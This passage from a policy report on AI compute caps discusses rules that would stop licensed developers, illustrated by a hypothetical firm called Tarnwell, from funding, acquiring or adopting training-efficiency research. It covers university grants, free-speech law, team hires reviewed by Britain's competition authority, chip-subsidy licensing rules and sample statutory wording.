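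A rule based on developer funding would have the reverse gap. It would cover Tarnwell's money but not public money, so a professor could build a research platform with Tarnwell's support and then run the efficiency experiments on a government grant. The rule would have to say whether paying for the platform counts as funding the experiments. An executive order of May 2025 directed officials to develop controls on dangerous gain-of-function research that has no federal funding, which implies that rules tied to federal funding had left too much out.

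Grants were also hard to track when recipients passed the money on. In 2014 NIH gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology through subawards, which pay another organisation to do part of a grant's work. In 2016 NIH accepted EcoHealth's argument that its experiments fell outside the pause, but required it to stop and report at once if a modified virus grew more than ten times as much as the original.

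In January 2023 the health department's inspector general published an audit of these grants. EcoHealth had submitted a progress report nearly two years late, and NIH had not followed up when it was overdue. NIH needed that report to conclude that virus growth had exceeded the limit. When NIH later asked for the Wuhan laboratory's scientific records, EcoHealth could not obtain them. The auditors also found that EcoHealth had not properly reported its subawards to the public. The audit did not try to determine where COVID-19 came from, and its findings do not show this.

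The same weakness exists in ordinary research funding. Schmidt Sciences lets grant recipients make subawards to other organisations, which the recipients choose and manage. If Tarnwell made a grant on those terms, it might not know which laboratory did the experiments. A research rule should require every organisation in the chain to accept the same limits and open its records to the regulator before the developer pays out any money. NIH wanted such records, but a developer may prefer not to have them, so the regulator needs its own access.

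A developer's money can also reach a university through another organisation. Google's terms allow payment through a donor-advised fund, a charity that holds a donor's money and distributes it on the donor's advice. The rule's wording therefore has to cover money that a developer gives through other organisations.

### Free speech and academic freedom

Opponents in the United States would probably challenge the rule under the First Amendment. They could cite the Supreme Court's two decisions in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, which concerned a law that funded work against HIV/AIDS abroad. The law required organisations that took the money to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution.

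In 2013 the Court voted six to two to strike down that condition for American organisations. The majority held that Congress may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. In 2020 the Court voted five to three that the organisations' legally separate foreign affiliates did not have this protection, because foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

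The 2013 decision would bear most directly on a rule that used public grants as leverage, for example by denying federal research money to any university that accepts developers' gifts for efficiency research. It would help a licensed developer such as Tarnwell less, because the company would be spending its own money and would not have to profess a belief. Tarnwell could still argue that the government was using the training licence to control research outside its licensed business. The government's best reply is that efficiency methods determine what a capped training run can produce, so the condition falls within the licence's subject.

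The 2020 decision would weaken a developer's case for its foreign subsidiaries. A laboratory that Tarnwell owns in Canada could not claim American free-speech rights in its own name, but Tarnwell would keep its own rights, including any right it has to pay for research abroad.

A more general objection is that a ban on funding a topic restricts speech by subject and by speaker. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that limited the sale and use of prescription records for drug marketing, and treated the creation and dissemination of information as speech. Efficiency research also produces information. In one respect, the objection is stronger against an actor rule than a content rule, because Tarnwell's lawyers will ask why everyone else may fund and publish a method dangerous enough to justify restricting Tarnwell's grants.

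The government could answer that it regulates payments for experiments and leaves everyone free to discuss the results. It might cite *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), in which the Court unanimously upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities if they denied military recruiters equal access, holding that the law regulated conduct. A court would probably find this argument more convincing for a contract that gives Tarnwell exclusive results than for a gift with no conditions. It would probably find the argument least convincing if the rule also stopped Tarnwell from paying for a conference.

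Academic freedom is a separate issue, which the Supreme Court called a special concern of the First Amendment in *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967). A rule that binds only the developer leaves professors free to choose their subjects, but they may not be able to afford the experiments without company chips. Some would avoid related subjects, such as measuring how fast efficiency improves, for fear of losing a sponsor. The best response is to make only the developer liable, rule quickly on doubtful projects, and use public money to replace the lost computing power. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for paying researchers to work on other things. Founded in 1994, it kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects so that they would not sell their skills to states seeking nuclear weapons.

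### Sample wording

The text below restricts rights, early access to results, and control over research topics. It does not restrict general gifts or most fellowships. The one-tenth limit is a placeholder.

1. "Support" means money, computation, model access, equipment or staff that a licensed developer gives a university, directly or through another person.
2. A licensed developer may support efficiency research at a university only if it:
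   - did not propose the topic, or select the project because it concerns efficiency;
   - receives no unpublished results, and no rights that the public does not have;
   - cannot delay publication, except for up to 30 days to remove confidential information that it supplied; and
   - provides no more than one tenth of the project's cost and one tenth of its computation.
3. The licensed developer shall require each recipient, including any recipient of a subaward, to accept these limits and let the regulator inspect its records. It shall stop its support if a recipient refuses.
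4. If a person works for both a licensed developer and a university, that person's efficiency research at the university counts as the developer's if the person also works on efficiency for the developer.
5. A breach by a licensed developer does not make the research unlawful or prevent the university from continuing or publishing it.
6. Support that meets these conditions is not commissioned research.

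Paragraph 4 is severe because it would make some professors choose between two jobs. A softer version would let them keep both if they took no part in efficiency work at the company, but nobody could stop them from talking to colleagues there.

### A project with two funders

A university group plans a three-year project to halve the number of training steps a model needs. A public agency provides $1.4 million of the $2 million budget for salaries and equipment, and Tarnwell provides the other $600,000 in cloud credits. The agency requires the group to publish its results, and Tarnwell asks for nothing in return.

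Tarnwell contributes 30% of the budget. At $4 an hour, its credits buy 150,000 H100-hours, or about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP at full speed, while the agency's money buys no computation. A rule based only on budget shares would treat Tarnwell as a minor funder, even though the experiments run entirely on its chips.

An exemption for all universities, or for all freely published work, would allow the project. A rule that covered only early access to results and rights over them would also allow it. A ban on all developer money would forbid Tarnwell's part. The sample wording would also forbid Tarnwell's part, because Tarnwell pays more than a tenth of the project's cost and provides more than a tenth of its computation.

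The group could keep the project by buying its computation from Tarnwell at the ordinary price, with another $600,000 of public money. The sale would fall under the exception for normal commercial sales, provided that Tarnwell didn't use the group's records. The group could also cut Tarnwell's credits to a tenth of the computation the project uses and get the rest elsewhere. Paragraph 5 would protect the agency's $1.4 million in either case, and would prevent Tarnwell from shutting down a project by making an unlawful donation to it.

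If Tarnwell insisted on 60 days' early access to the results, even a $50,000 contribution would breach the sample wording. The whole project would then count as commissioned research, even though the agency had paid for 97.5% of it.

The wording doesn't cover grants that free up a group's other money. Tarnwell could give the same group $600,000 to study how models make mistakes, and the group could then move its own discretionary funds from that subject to the efficiency project. Public agencies usually limit how recipients may move grant money between projects, but universities can use gift funds much more flexibly. A cap on a developer's total support for any one group would reduce the problem, but it would also reduce support for safety research. It wouldn't be worthwhile unless such substitution turned out to be common.

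## Covering acquisitions, team hires and technology licences

A ban on commissioned research doesn't cover results that already exist when a licensed developer obtains them. Once Pellam, the ten-person firm in the earlier examples, has finished an efficiency method, Tarnwell can buy or license the method, or hire the people who developed it.

Investors may finance the work on the prospect of a sale alone. Suppose the experiments cost $8 million and succeed one time in four. If Tarnwell is the only buyer, it has to pay $32 million for Pellam's investors to break even on average. But a technology licence need not be exclusive. If seven licensed developers each pay $5 million, Pellam takes in $35 million, which is more than its investors need to break even. A rule that did not cover finished methods would create a market among licensed developers for research they are not allowed to do themselves.

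### People, know-how and legal rights

Such a deal can transfer three things:

- Legal rights are permissions to use patents, code and trade secrets. They exist on paper, so an inspector can find them.
- Know-how is unpublished knowledge of what works, such as training code, settings and records of failed experiments. Some of it is in files and some only in researchers' heads.
- People bring their know-how with them, along with the skill to find new methods.

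Under a research ban, Pellam's researchers may not do efficiency research once they join Tarnwell, so Tarnwell gains mostly what they already know. That includes which published methods aren't worth trying, and no rule can remove that knowledge.

Trade secret law already bars researchers who change jobs from using their old employer's secrets, though they may use their general skill and experience. Microsoft said it licensed the technology of Inflection, an American chatbot start-up whose staff it had hired, so that the new employees could use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit.

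A rule that forbids licensed developers to take such licences can't rely on trade secret law to keep unpublished methods out, because only the owner of a secret can sue, and an owner that wants the deal to go ahead won't. The rule has to restrict the developer's *use* of the method and let the regulator enforce it.

### The deals so far

In a licence-and-hire deal, a company hires much of a start-up's team and licenses its technology, while the start-up continues as a separate firm. The values below come from press reports because the companies have mostly not published their terms.

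| Buyer and start-up | Date | Who moved | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection (chatbots) | March 2024 | Almost the whole team, including two founders | About $650 million |
| Amazon and Adept (AI agents) | June 2024 | The chief executive, other founders and most of the staff | About $330 million |
| Google and Character.AI (chatbots) | August 2024 | Two founders and about 30 of 130 staff | About $2.7 billion |
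| Google and Windsurf (coding tools) | July 2025 | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff in all | About $2.4 billion |
| Nvidia and Groq (chips for running models) | December 2025 | The founder, the president and other staff | About $20 billion |
| Google and Hume AI (voice models) | January 2026 | The chief executive and about seven engineers | Undisclosed |

An ownership test would miss all of these deals, because the buyer took no controlling stake. A test based on total headcount would also miss some of them. Google hired fewer than a quarter of Character.AI's staff, but they included Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the Transformer paper, and others who had trained the company's models.

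The Inflection deal is the best documented, because Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft did five things:

- It offered jobs to Inflection's employees.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement.
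- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend it.
- It agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection for a time, as technical support.

The CMA removed the sums from the published text. The decision also shows that a deal about a chatbot could matter for efficiency, because Inflection's team had worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build and tune what Inflection called one of the world's largest computing clusters. The staff took that experience to Microsoft.

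### Why the CMA called a hiring a merger

Under Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, a merger happens when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, so a buyer can acquire one without buying a company. The Supreme Court has distinguished this from acquiring "bare assets", the equipment and staff that anyone could assemble on the open market. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asks whether the buyer got more than it could have assembled that way, and whether the extra value comes from the assets having already worked together.

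Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. The Inflection employees it hired had each resigned and accepted an individual offer, and no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. Other employees stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Inflection kept its products and could still license its technology to anyone, and Microsoft did not take over any users of Pi, Inflection's chatbot.

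The CMA looked at the result instead. Although the staff had individual contracts, Microsoft had obtained a team with shared know-how, existing projects and established ways of working, which could start on Microsoft's products at once. Microsoft made its offers only after securing the waiver of claims, and the remaining company needed technical help from its former staff. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have been enough to count as a merger even without the licence.

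The law also has a size test. Inflection's British turnover was too small to meet it, so the CMA used the share of visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70%, of which Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. Microsoft's share included OpenAI's ChatGPT because the CMA considered that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI's policy.

A research rule should leave out this market-share step. A start-up's share of chatbot visits has no bearing on how good its training methods are, and a research firm like Pellam has no such visits.

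The precedent has limits. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had not examined a hiring deal of this kind before. The CMA made its finding in a first-stage review, where it needs only to believe that a merger *may* have taken place. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor, so Microsoft had little reason to challenge the reasoning in court.

### The United States and the European Union

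American companies must notify the government of large acquisitions of shares or assets before completing them. Under long-standing practice, an exclusive licence can count as an asset but a non-exclusive one doesn't, and hiring people is not an acquisition. A deal that combines a non-exclusive licence with hiring can therefore go ahead without a filing.

The authorities can still investigate afterwards. The Justice Department was reportedly examining Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025, and in January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said the agency would look at whether companies use such deals to avoid merger review. No American authority appears to have blocked or undone such a deal.

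The European Commission took the same view of the Inflection deal as the CMA, but the deal fell below its turnover thresholds. Seven member states had asked it to review the deal anyway, but they withdrew their requests in September 2024, after the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission may not accept cases that the referring states have no power to review themselves. In May 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on new merger guidelines, but guidelines can't change the thresholds, which are set in the EU's merger regulation.

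For a research rule, the main lesson is the need for early notice. The CMA issued its decision five and a half months after Microsoft announced the deal, long after the staff had moved. Competition authorities can order a company to sell what it bought, but a regulator can't make Tarnwell's engineers forget what they know. Tarnwell should have to report a team hire before the first person starts.

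### Turning the CMA's test into a research rule

The CMA's main idea is useful because it distinguishes hiring a team from hiring individuals. But a drafter can't simply copy the test, because it depends on whether the start-up's activities continue under the buyer. Under a research ban, Tarnwell would have to end Pellam's efficiency research on the day it hired the team. It could then argue that nothing had continued, so it had acquired no enterprise and was free to use the team's methods.

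The research version of the test should therefore look back at what the people did before they moved. If they had carried out a substantial part of another organisation's efficiency research, Tarnwell has acquired that research. Counting only researchers who worked on training methods would probably bring the Character.AI deal within the rule, and would exclude a case where Tarnwell hires 30 salespeople from a firm with five researchers.

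A fixed number makes the rule easier to follow. The law could presume a team hire if the developer hires at least half of an organisation's efficiency researchers within 24 months. Without the time window, Tarnwell could avoid the rule by hiring them in small groups. Payment to the old employer is also good evidence of a team hire, because companies don't normally pay for a waiver when they hire one person who answered an advertisement.

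Individual researchers should stay free to change jobs, even when one person knows an important method. A rule against hiring that person would punish them for what they know. The rules should instead restrict Tarnwell's use of the method, whoever brings it.

### Licences without hiring

Tarnwell may need only a good set of code and notes. The closest American model for a rule on licences is the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories. Companies that take the money accept two restrictions, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. They may not materially expand chip production in countries of concern for ten years, and they may not take part in certain joint research or technology licensing with "foreign entities of concern", such as companies controlled by the Chinese government.

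The rules in 15 CFR Part 231 define joint research and technology licensing broadly. Joint research is any research and development that two or more parties undertake together, including in a joint venture (Code of Federal Regulations, *Joint research*). Research and development includes extending scientific findings "into practical application" and testing models, devices and processes (Code of Federal Regulations, *Research and development*, 2023). Technology licensing means any agreement, even an implied one, through which one party makes its trade secrets or know-how available to another.

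These definitions would suit an efficiency rule well. If Pellam licensed a finished method to Tarnwell and sent two engineers to make it work in a large training run, the licence would count as technology licensing and the engineers' work as joint research. But the chip rules are meant to stop technology flowing out, so a drafter would have to restrict what the licensed developer receives instead.

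SIA (2023), the chip makers' trade association, complained that the draft rule covered ordinary business activities. The Commerce Department then added exceptions, which it explains in the final rule's preamble on GovInfo. Some of these exceptions would work badly in an efficiency rule.

| Exception in the chip rules | Effect if an efficiency rule copied it |
|---|---|
| Research and licensing between related companies | Tarnwell could buy Pellam outright and treat the method as an internal transfer |
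| Licences to use a product that the company sells | Tarnwell could buy chips together with their software |
| Joint work on the specification of a product that one party will sell to the other | Tarnwell and a chip maker could design faster training software together, as long as Tarnwell bought it |
| Warranty, service and customer support | A chip maker could repair a slow operation for Tarnwell |
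| Work on technical standards | Tarnwell could help to agree common number formats |

The exception for related companies is harmless in the chip rules, which are concerned with foreign parties, but it would defeat the restriction in an efficiency rule, because a takeover makes the seller a related company. The exception for product specifications would be almost as bad, since a training library is a product. The exceptions for product licences and repairs are useful.

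Commerce refused to exempt work on publicly available technology, reasoning that joint research can extend public knowledge. It also left "relates to" undefined, but considered it reasonable to read the phrase as covering any joint research or licensing that would need an export licence or involves chips on a list of those critical to national security. An efficiency rule has no such lists to refer to unless the regulator writes one.

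The penalties also differ. If the subsidised company itself breaks the technology restriction, Commerce must recover the whole subsidy. If a related company does something the recipient is barred from doing, Commerce can choose a milder remedy. An efficiency rule should probably allow that discretion in every case, because a regulator might hesitate to enforce it if a single forbidden technology licence would end a company's right to train models.

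### New York's clause on full rights

The clause that New York dropped from the RAISE Act in 2026 applied to anyone who bought a frontier model, not only to those who bought one from a university. Under the 2025 State Senate text, the buyer took on the large developer's duties only if it received the right to resell the model and the seller kept no rights to it.

The clause would have been easy to avoid. If the seller had kept the right to use the model for its own research, the duties would not have passed to the buyer. Non-exclusive licences like Microsoft's would never have triggered the clause. Because it covered only whole models, a company could also have bought every training method behind a model without taking on any duty.

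The amended Act, as posted on the New York State Senate website, requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of the model changes. The original training run and any later fine-tuning both count towards the Act's compute threshold, so a buyer that fine-tuned a purchased model might count as a frontier developer, but the text is unclear on this.

An efficiency rule shouldn't depend on ownership, because Tarnwell can train with a method whether it owns it, shares it with six competitors or has only a promise that nobody will sue.

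### Four ways to treat acquired methods

The simplest rule, free use, lets a developer use whatever it acquires and forbids only further research. It avoids arguments about where methods came from, and it lets the founders of small firms sell their companies. But Tarnwell would wait for start-ups to do the research. It could announce what it pays for finished methods, and the start-ups could also sell the same method to every other developer.

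Under a dated inventory, the developer lists the acquired methods it may use and may use no others. The chip rules work this way for older agreements. A company may continue joint research and licensing that was under way when Commerce named the sensitive technologies, but only if its funding agreement lists that work. Commerce can still make stopping that work a condition of the subsidy.

The choice of date matters most. If the inventory closes when each deal is signed, the parties can still avoid the rule by waiting to sign until the start-up has finished its research. If it closes on a single fixed date, such as the day the law takes effect, methods developed later never qualify. Within a few years, that amounts to a ban on buying unpublished methods.

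Companies may also rush to start work before a fixed date. One commenter on the chip rules warned Commerce about "late-appearing joint research" that companies might begin so they could claim it was already under way. SIA commented on the draft in May 2023 and the final rule appeared in September, so companies had at least four months' warning. To avoid this, a legislature could use the day the bill was introduced as the cutoff. Tarnwell might also put vague entries on its list, such as "improved attention method", and later claim that a new method was the one it meant. To prevent this, it should have to deposit the code with the regulator.

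Under a **quarantine**, the developer may acquire a method but not use it until some period has passed, say two years. The start-up could still be sold, although at a lower price. But a quarantine delays the developer only once. If acquired methods cut the computation needed for a given result threefold each year, a two-year quarantine would leave Tarnwell needing nine times as much computation as it otherwise would. From the third year on, it would improve as fast as before.

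If the period starts at signing, Tarnwell could shorten even that delay by licensing a half-finished method and letting the period run while the start-up completes it. The period should start only when the start-up has finished the method and deposited it.

Quarantine is also hard to apply to what people remember. A regulator could keep the hired researchers away from Tarnwell's training team, but they might still share what they know with colleagues. The research ban makes the quarantine easier to enforce. A developer accused of taking a trade secret can normally defend itself by showing that it discovered the method independently, but Tarnwell is not allowed to do efficiency research. If a quarantined method turns up in its training code, Tarnwell has broken either the quarantine or the research ban.

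Under **prior approval**, the developer asks the regulator before using each method. This suits unusual cases, such as a method that makes models easier to inspect and also saves computation. But it depends on the regulator's judgement, and Tarnwell would know far more about the method than the regulator. Tarnwell could submit dozens of minor methods at once, or describe an efficiency method as a safety measure.

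The regulator could approve a method on condition that the developer's compute cap falls by the proportion of compute the method saves. If a method saves 30%, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would become 7 × 10^23, and Tarnwell's effective compute would stay the same. Someone would have to measure the saving, and Tarnwell would want the figure to be low. It could get a low figure by testing the method in a small run, since the MIT experiments on older methods suggest that a method that helps a great deal in a large run may show almost no gain in a small one.

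A fixed-date inventory, with approval for exceptions, seems the best of these options. It is the only one that removes the reward for waiting, and the regulator would have to judge only the methods for which a developer seeks an exception. Start-ups that work on efficiency would lose out, because they could no longer sell unpublished methods to the richest buyers, only to unlicensed companies.

### Efficiency gains inside vendor software and chips

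Tarnwell also gets better methods without any special deal when its suppliers improve their products. A ban on all such gains would stop Tarnwell from installing software updates.

Many of these gains don't loosen a compute cap. Suppose Tarnwell trains a model with 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, and its software gets 35% of the chips' full speed. The run takes about 33 days. If the chip maker's next update raises the figure to 42%, the run takes about 28 days and still uses 10^24 FLOP, so Tarnwell saves money but the model is no more capable. The update matters mainly for limits on hardware, such as Scher and colleagues' proposal to leave 16-chip clusters unmonitored, because each cluster could do a fifth more work in the same time.

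Other updates reduce the amount of arithmetic needed for training. If the chip maker's training library adds an optimiser that needs 20% fewer steps, Tarnwell's effective compute at the same cap rises to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule should apply only to this second kind of update.

Whether low-precision arithmetic lowers a training run's FLOP total depends on how the law counts operations. If every operation counts as one, a chip that handles 8-bit numbers quickly saves time but not FLOP. If the law weights each operation by its number of bits, as American export controls do when they rate chips, moving a run from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic halves the counted total. Tarnwell could then do twice as much training under the same cap. An unweighted count avoids this problem.

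A drafter could allow software that does reduce the arithmetic if the vendor sells it to everyone on the same terms. This keeps ordinary purchases simple, but the largest customers have a lot of influence over what a vendor builds. Tarnwell could make a $2 billion chip order depend on a feature, and the vendor could then release it to all its customers. The ban on commissioned research would cover Tarnwell's request, but an inspector would have to find it. Requiring the product to also have a real market among unlicensed customers would make the arrangement harder, though perhaps not by much, since anyone who trains models wants faster training.

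Some vendors would themselves be licensed developers. Google designs chips and training software and also trains frontier models, so the ban would apply to its software teams. Nvidia is a more difficult case because most AI laboratories use its software. It also trains and releases its own models, and if it had to hold a licence, the ban would restrict the research behind that software. That would slow everyone, including companies the rule was meant to leave alone. A legislature could exempt Nvidia's software division, but then one licence holder could do research that the others may not.

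### Sample wording

The text below uses a fixed date and treats hiring a team as acquiring its methods. The figures of one half and 24 months are placeholders.

1. "Acquired method" means an efficiency method that the public could not freely read when a licensed developer obtained it from another person, whether by purchase, licence, merger, hiring or any other means.
2. A licensed developer shall not use an acquired method to train a general-purpose AI model unless:
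   - the person who found the method had finished it before the day this Act was introduced, and the developer has listed it and deposited its code with the regulator; or
   - the regulator has approved its use.
3. A licensed developer acquires a research team if, within any period of 24 months, it hires people who did a substantial part of another organisation's efficiency research. The regulator shall presume this if the developer:
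   - hires at least half of the people who did that research; or
   - hires any of them and also pays their former employer for a licence or a waiver of claims.
4. A licensed developer shall notify the regulator at least 30 days before the first member of an acquired team starts work. Every unpublished efficiency method that the team worked on counts as an acquired method.
5. A licence to a licensed developer shall not cover efficiency methods that the other party finishes after the date of the agreement.
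6. Nothing in this Part stops a person from changing employer or using general skill and experience.
7. Paragraph 2 does not apply to a method inside a product that the supplier sells on the same terms to customers who are not licensed developers, if no licensed developer requested the method.
8. If an acquired method appears in a licensed developer's training system, the developer must prove that its use was lawful.

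Under paragraph 1, a method stays an acquired method even if someone publishes it later. Otherwise Tarnwell could avoid the rules on acquired methods by buying a secret method and posting it online the next day. Paragraph 8 is strict, but Tarnwell, unlike the regulator, has the records that show where its code came from.

### Twenty of 25 researchers

Dunmere is a hypothetical start-up with 25 researchers who all work on training methods. Tarnwell hires 20 of them. It pays Dunmere $200 million for a non-exclusive licence and a waiver of claims, and the other five researchers stay to run the company.

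Dunmere's methods fall into three groups. It finished the oldest before the law's cut-off date, and they reduce training computation by 10%. Methods that it finished later reduce the remainder by 20%. A third group is still unfinished and might save another 25%. Assuming that the savings multiply, which probably overstates the total, Tarnwell's effective compute at a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be:

| Treatment of Dunmere's methods | Effective compute at once | After two years |
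|---|---|---|
| Free use | 1.39 × 10^24 | 1.39 × 10^24 |
| Free use, if the licence also covers later improvements | 1.39 × 10^24 | up to 1.85 × 10^24 |
| Inventory that closes at signing | 1.39 × 10^24 | 1.39 × 10^24 |
| Two-year quarantine | 1 × 10^24 | 1.39 × 10^24 |
| Inventory with a fixed date | 1.11 × 10^24 | 1.11 × 10^24 |

The second row depends on the five researchers who stayed. They work for an unlicensed company, so they may lawfully finish the third group of methods, and Tarnwell's $200 million is plenty to fund the work. Microsoft's licence from Inflection covered the technology as it stood on the date of the agreement, and paragraph 5 would require the same limit here.

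Under the sample wording, Tarnwell has acquired a research team because it hired 80% of Dunmere's researchers and also paid for a licence and a waiver. It must give 30 days' notice, and may list and use only the oldest group of methods. The 20 researchers can work on anything at Tarnwell except efficiency.

Suppose Tarnwell also agrees to lend eight of them back to Dunmere for six months, as Microsoft agreed to lend staff to Inflection. If the eight help finish the third group of methods, Tarnwell's employees are doing efficiency research, which the ban forbids wherever they work. They could still help Dunmere with its accounts system or its customers.

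Tarnwell might instead drop the licence and hire eight researchers in the first year and 12 in the second. Paragraph 3 would still apply, since all 20 moved within 24 months. If it hired only 12 in that time, they would be just under half, and the regulator would have to show that those 12 had done a substantial part of the research. Tarnwell could not use their unpublished methods in either case, but it would not have to give notice, so the regulator might never learn that the methods had moved.

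Dunmere could also publish the newer methods a week before signing. They would then be public before Tarnwell obtained them, so they would not count as acquired methods, and Tarnwell's right to use them would depend on the rule for published work.

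## Deciding whether developers may adopt published methods

If Dunmere publishes its newer methods a week before the deal, Tarnwell's gain depends on what a licensed developer may do with public work. The effect of any research ban depends on this too. If the law bans only discovery, a developer stops looking for efficiency methods but keeps adopting other people's, so its training improves as fast as outsiders publish. If the law also bans adoption, the developer's methods stay as they were on the day the law took effect, while students and foreign competitors use better ones.

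### How fast free adoption loosens a cap

Let C be the cap, g the factor by which better methods improve efficiency each year, s the share of that gain that comes from outside the developer, and t the time in years. Gains multiply, so s is a share of the logarithm of g. If g is 3 and s is one half, outsiders contribute a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year, and the developer's own research contributes another 1.7. A developer that gives up its own research and adopts everything else has

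usable effective compute = C × g^(s t)

The table shows the result after two years under a cap of 10^26 FLOP. It uses g = 3, the rate Scher and colleagues assume, and g = 6, the benchmark study's central estimate for the most capable models.

| Share of the gain from outside | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

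Without a research ban, the developer would get the result in the bottom row, whatever share s of the gain comes from outside. With the ban, it needs t/s years to reach the level it would otherwise reach in t years. If half the gain comes from outside, two years of progress take four years.

Nobody seems to have measured the share s. In Barnett's catalogue, 12 of DeepSeek-V3's 17 methods came from outside DeepSeek, and s = 12/17 would give 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP after two years at g = 3. But nine of those 12 came from other companies, and the ban would end efficiency research at any of them that held a licence. Counting only the three university methods would give 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Both figures are rough because they weight every method equally.

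The formula assumes that the developer adopts each method on the day it appears and gets the whole saving. It also assumes that methods help as much under a fixed cap as they did while training runs were growing, which the MIT experiments give reason to doubt. Both assumptions probably make the formula overestimate the leak.

A third assumption, that outsiders keep working at their old pace, could make the figures too low. Researchers barred from efficiency work at Tarnwell can do it at Pellam, and investors would know that the largest companies had stopped this work. If outside work sped up by half, the middle row would rise to 5.2 × 10^26 at g = 3 and about 1.5 × 10^27 at g = 6. If it doubled in speed, Tarnwell would be where it would have been without the ban. Outsiders might instead slow down, since they build on papers that the licensed developers would no longer write.

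A ban on everyone should affect outside work much more than a rule that binds only developers, which would not penalise outsiders. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

### Why adoption takes experiments

A university group publishes an optimiser that reaches the same result in 20% fewer training steps. It tested the optimiser on models that took up to 10^21 FLOP, and Tarnwell's next run will use 10^26, which is 100,000 times as much. Before trusting the optimiser with that run, Tarnwell's engineers would probably:

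1. rewrite the code for Tarnwell's own system and check that it gives the published result at the published size;
2. tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model;
3. repeat the comparison at larger sizes to see whether the saving survives;
4. fix whatever breaks.

Testing the old optimiser and five settings of the new one at both 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP per run, then running the old one and the best new setting at 10^24, takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 2.7% of the cap and far more than most universities could afford.

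All four steps count as efficiency research under the sample wording for commissioned work. A legislature that meant to ban only discovery would therefore also ban most adoption. Tarnwell could hardly pay an outsider to do the tests, since that would be commissioned research. It would have to risk using the method untested in its largest run, or wait until a chip maker added it to a training library sold to everyone.

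Exempting everything a developer calls adaptation would undermine the ban, because the engineers may have to invent something in step 4. If a developer could repair 50 mediocre published ideas in any way it liked, it would be running a research programme.

### Separating adaptation from discovery

It is hard to decide whether developers may adopt published methods, partly because research often consists of trying things and keeping what works. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) raises this problem with proposals to ban recursive self-improvement. He asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Without a clear definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. The same uncertainty applies to a human team that adapts a method from a paper.

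The most useful test is probably whether every element of the method appeared in a publication before the experiments began. Scher suggests a similar test for training code, in which reviewers check that each algorithm was either previously known or irrelevant to frontier AI. A stricter version would let the developer vary only the settings that the publication describes as adjustable.

The size of the saving is also evidence. If the published saving is 20% and Tarnwell gets 35%, somebody at Tarnwell may have improved the method. But some methods save more in larger runs, so a high figure should prompt an inquiry but doesn't prove that anyone changed the method.

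A limit on computation also helps, provided that failed attempts count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers should count all the resources they use to develop a model, including those used on versions they discard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving discarded branches out. If adaptation runs counted towards the cap, the 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP would come out of Tarnwell's 10^26. That wouldn't deter Tarnwell from adopting a method that saves 20%, but it would discourage large numbers of speculative trials.

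Combinations of published methods are harder to regulate. Thirty methods make 435 pairs, and perhaps nobody knows which pairs work well together. That knowledge is valuable because the savings from separate methods seldom multiply in full. Tarnwell could learn something new by testing all 435 pairs, even though every method is public. The law could instead let it test each method once against its current system, which means 30 comparisons.

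| What Tarnwell does | Sensible classification |
|---|---|
| Reruns the published experiment with the published settings | Adaptation |
| Tries six learning rates within the range the paper gives | Adaptation |
| Finds that the method fails in large models and drops it | Adaptation, though the failure is useful knowledge |
| Adds a step that the paper doesn't contain, to stop training from becoming unstable | Discovery |
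| Has an AI agent try 435 pairs of published methods and keep the best | Discovery |

The unstable optimiser is the case most likely to cause trouble in practice. Tarnwell can't repair it, and asking the authors to repair it might count as requesting research. The rules could let Tarnwell report the fault publicly, without paying or privately contacting anyone. Such a report would show the whole field what Tarnwell needs, but it would be hard to forbid without also forbidding ordinary scientific criticism.

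Engineers will sometimes make discoveries by accident, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require each state to set up secure channels for reporting and containing them. The rules could similarly require a licensed developer to deposit such a finding with the regulator and keep it out of its training runs.

A plan filed beforehand would make all these tests easier to apply. It could be a single page naming the paper, the settings to vary and the sizes to test. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans, partly because this leaves violators few excuses, since either the reviewers misjudged the plan or the researchers went around the process. He also warns that it is hard to predict where research will lead.

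### Free adoption

Under the simplest design, a developer may use any efficiency method that the public can read, and may run adaptation experiments within the tests above. Casper and colleagues propose a similar exemption in compute accounting, which would leave out the computation behind open models and data that a developer gets free from others. They argue that it is often impossible to trace what went into such resources, and that anyone can download them and so reach the same level without effort.

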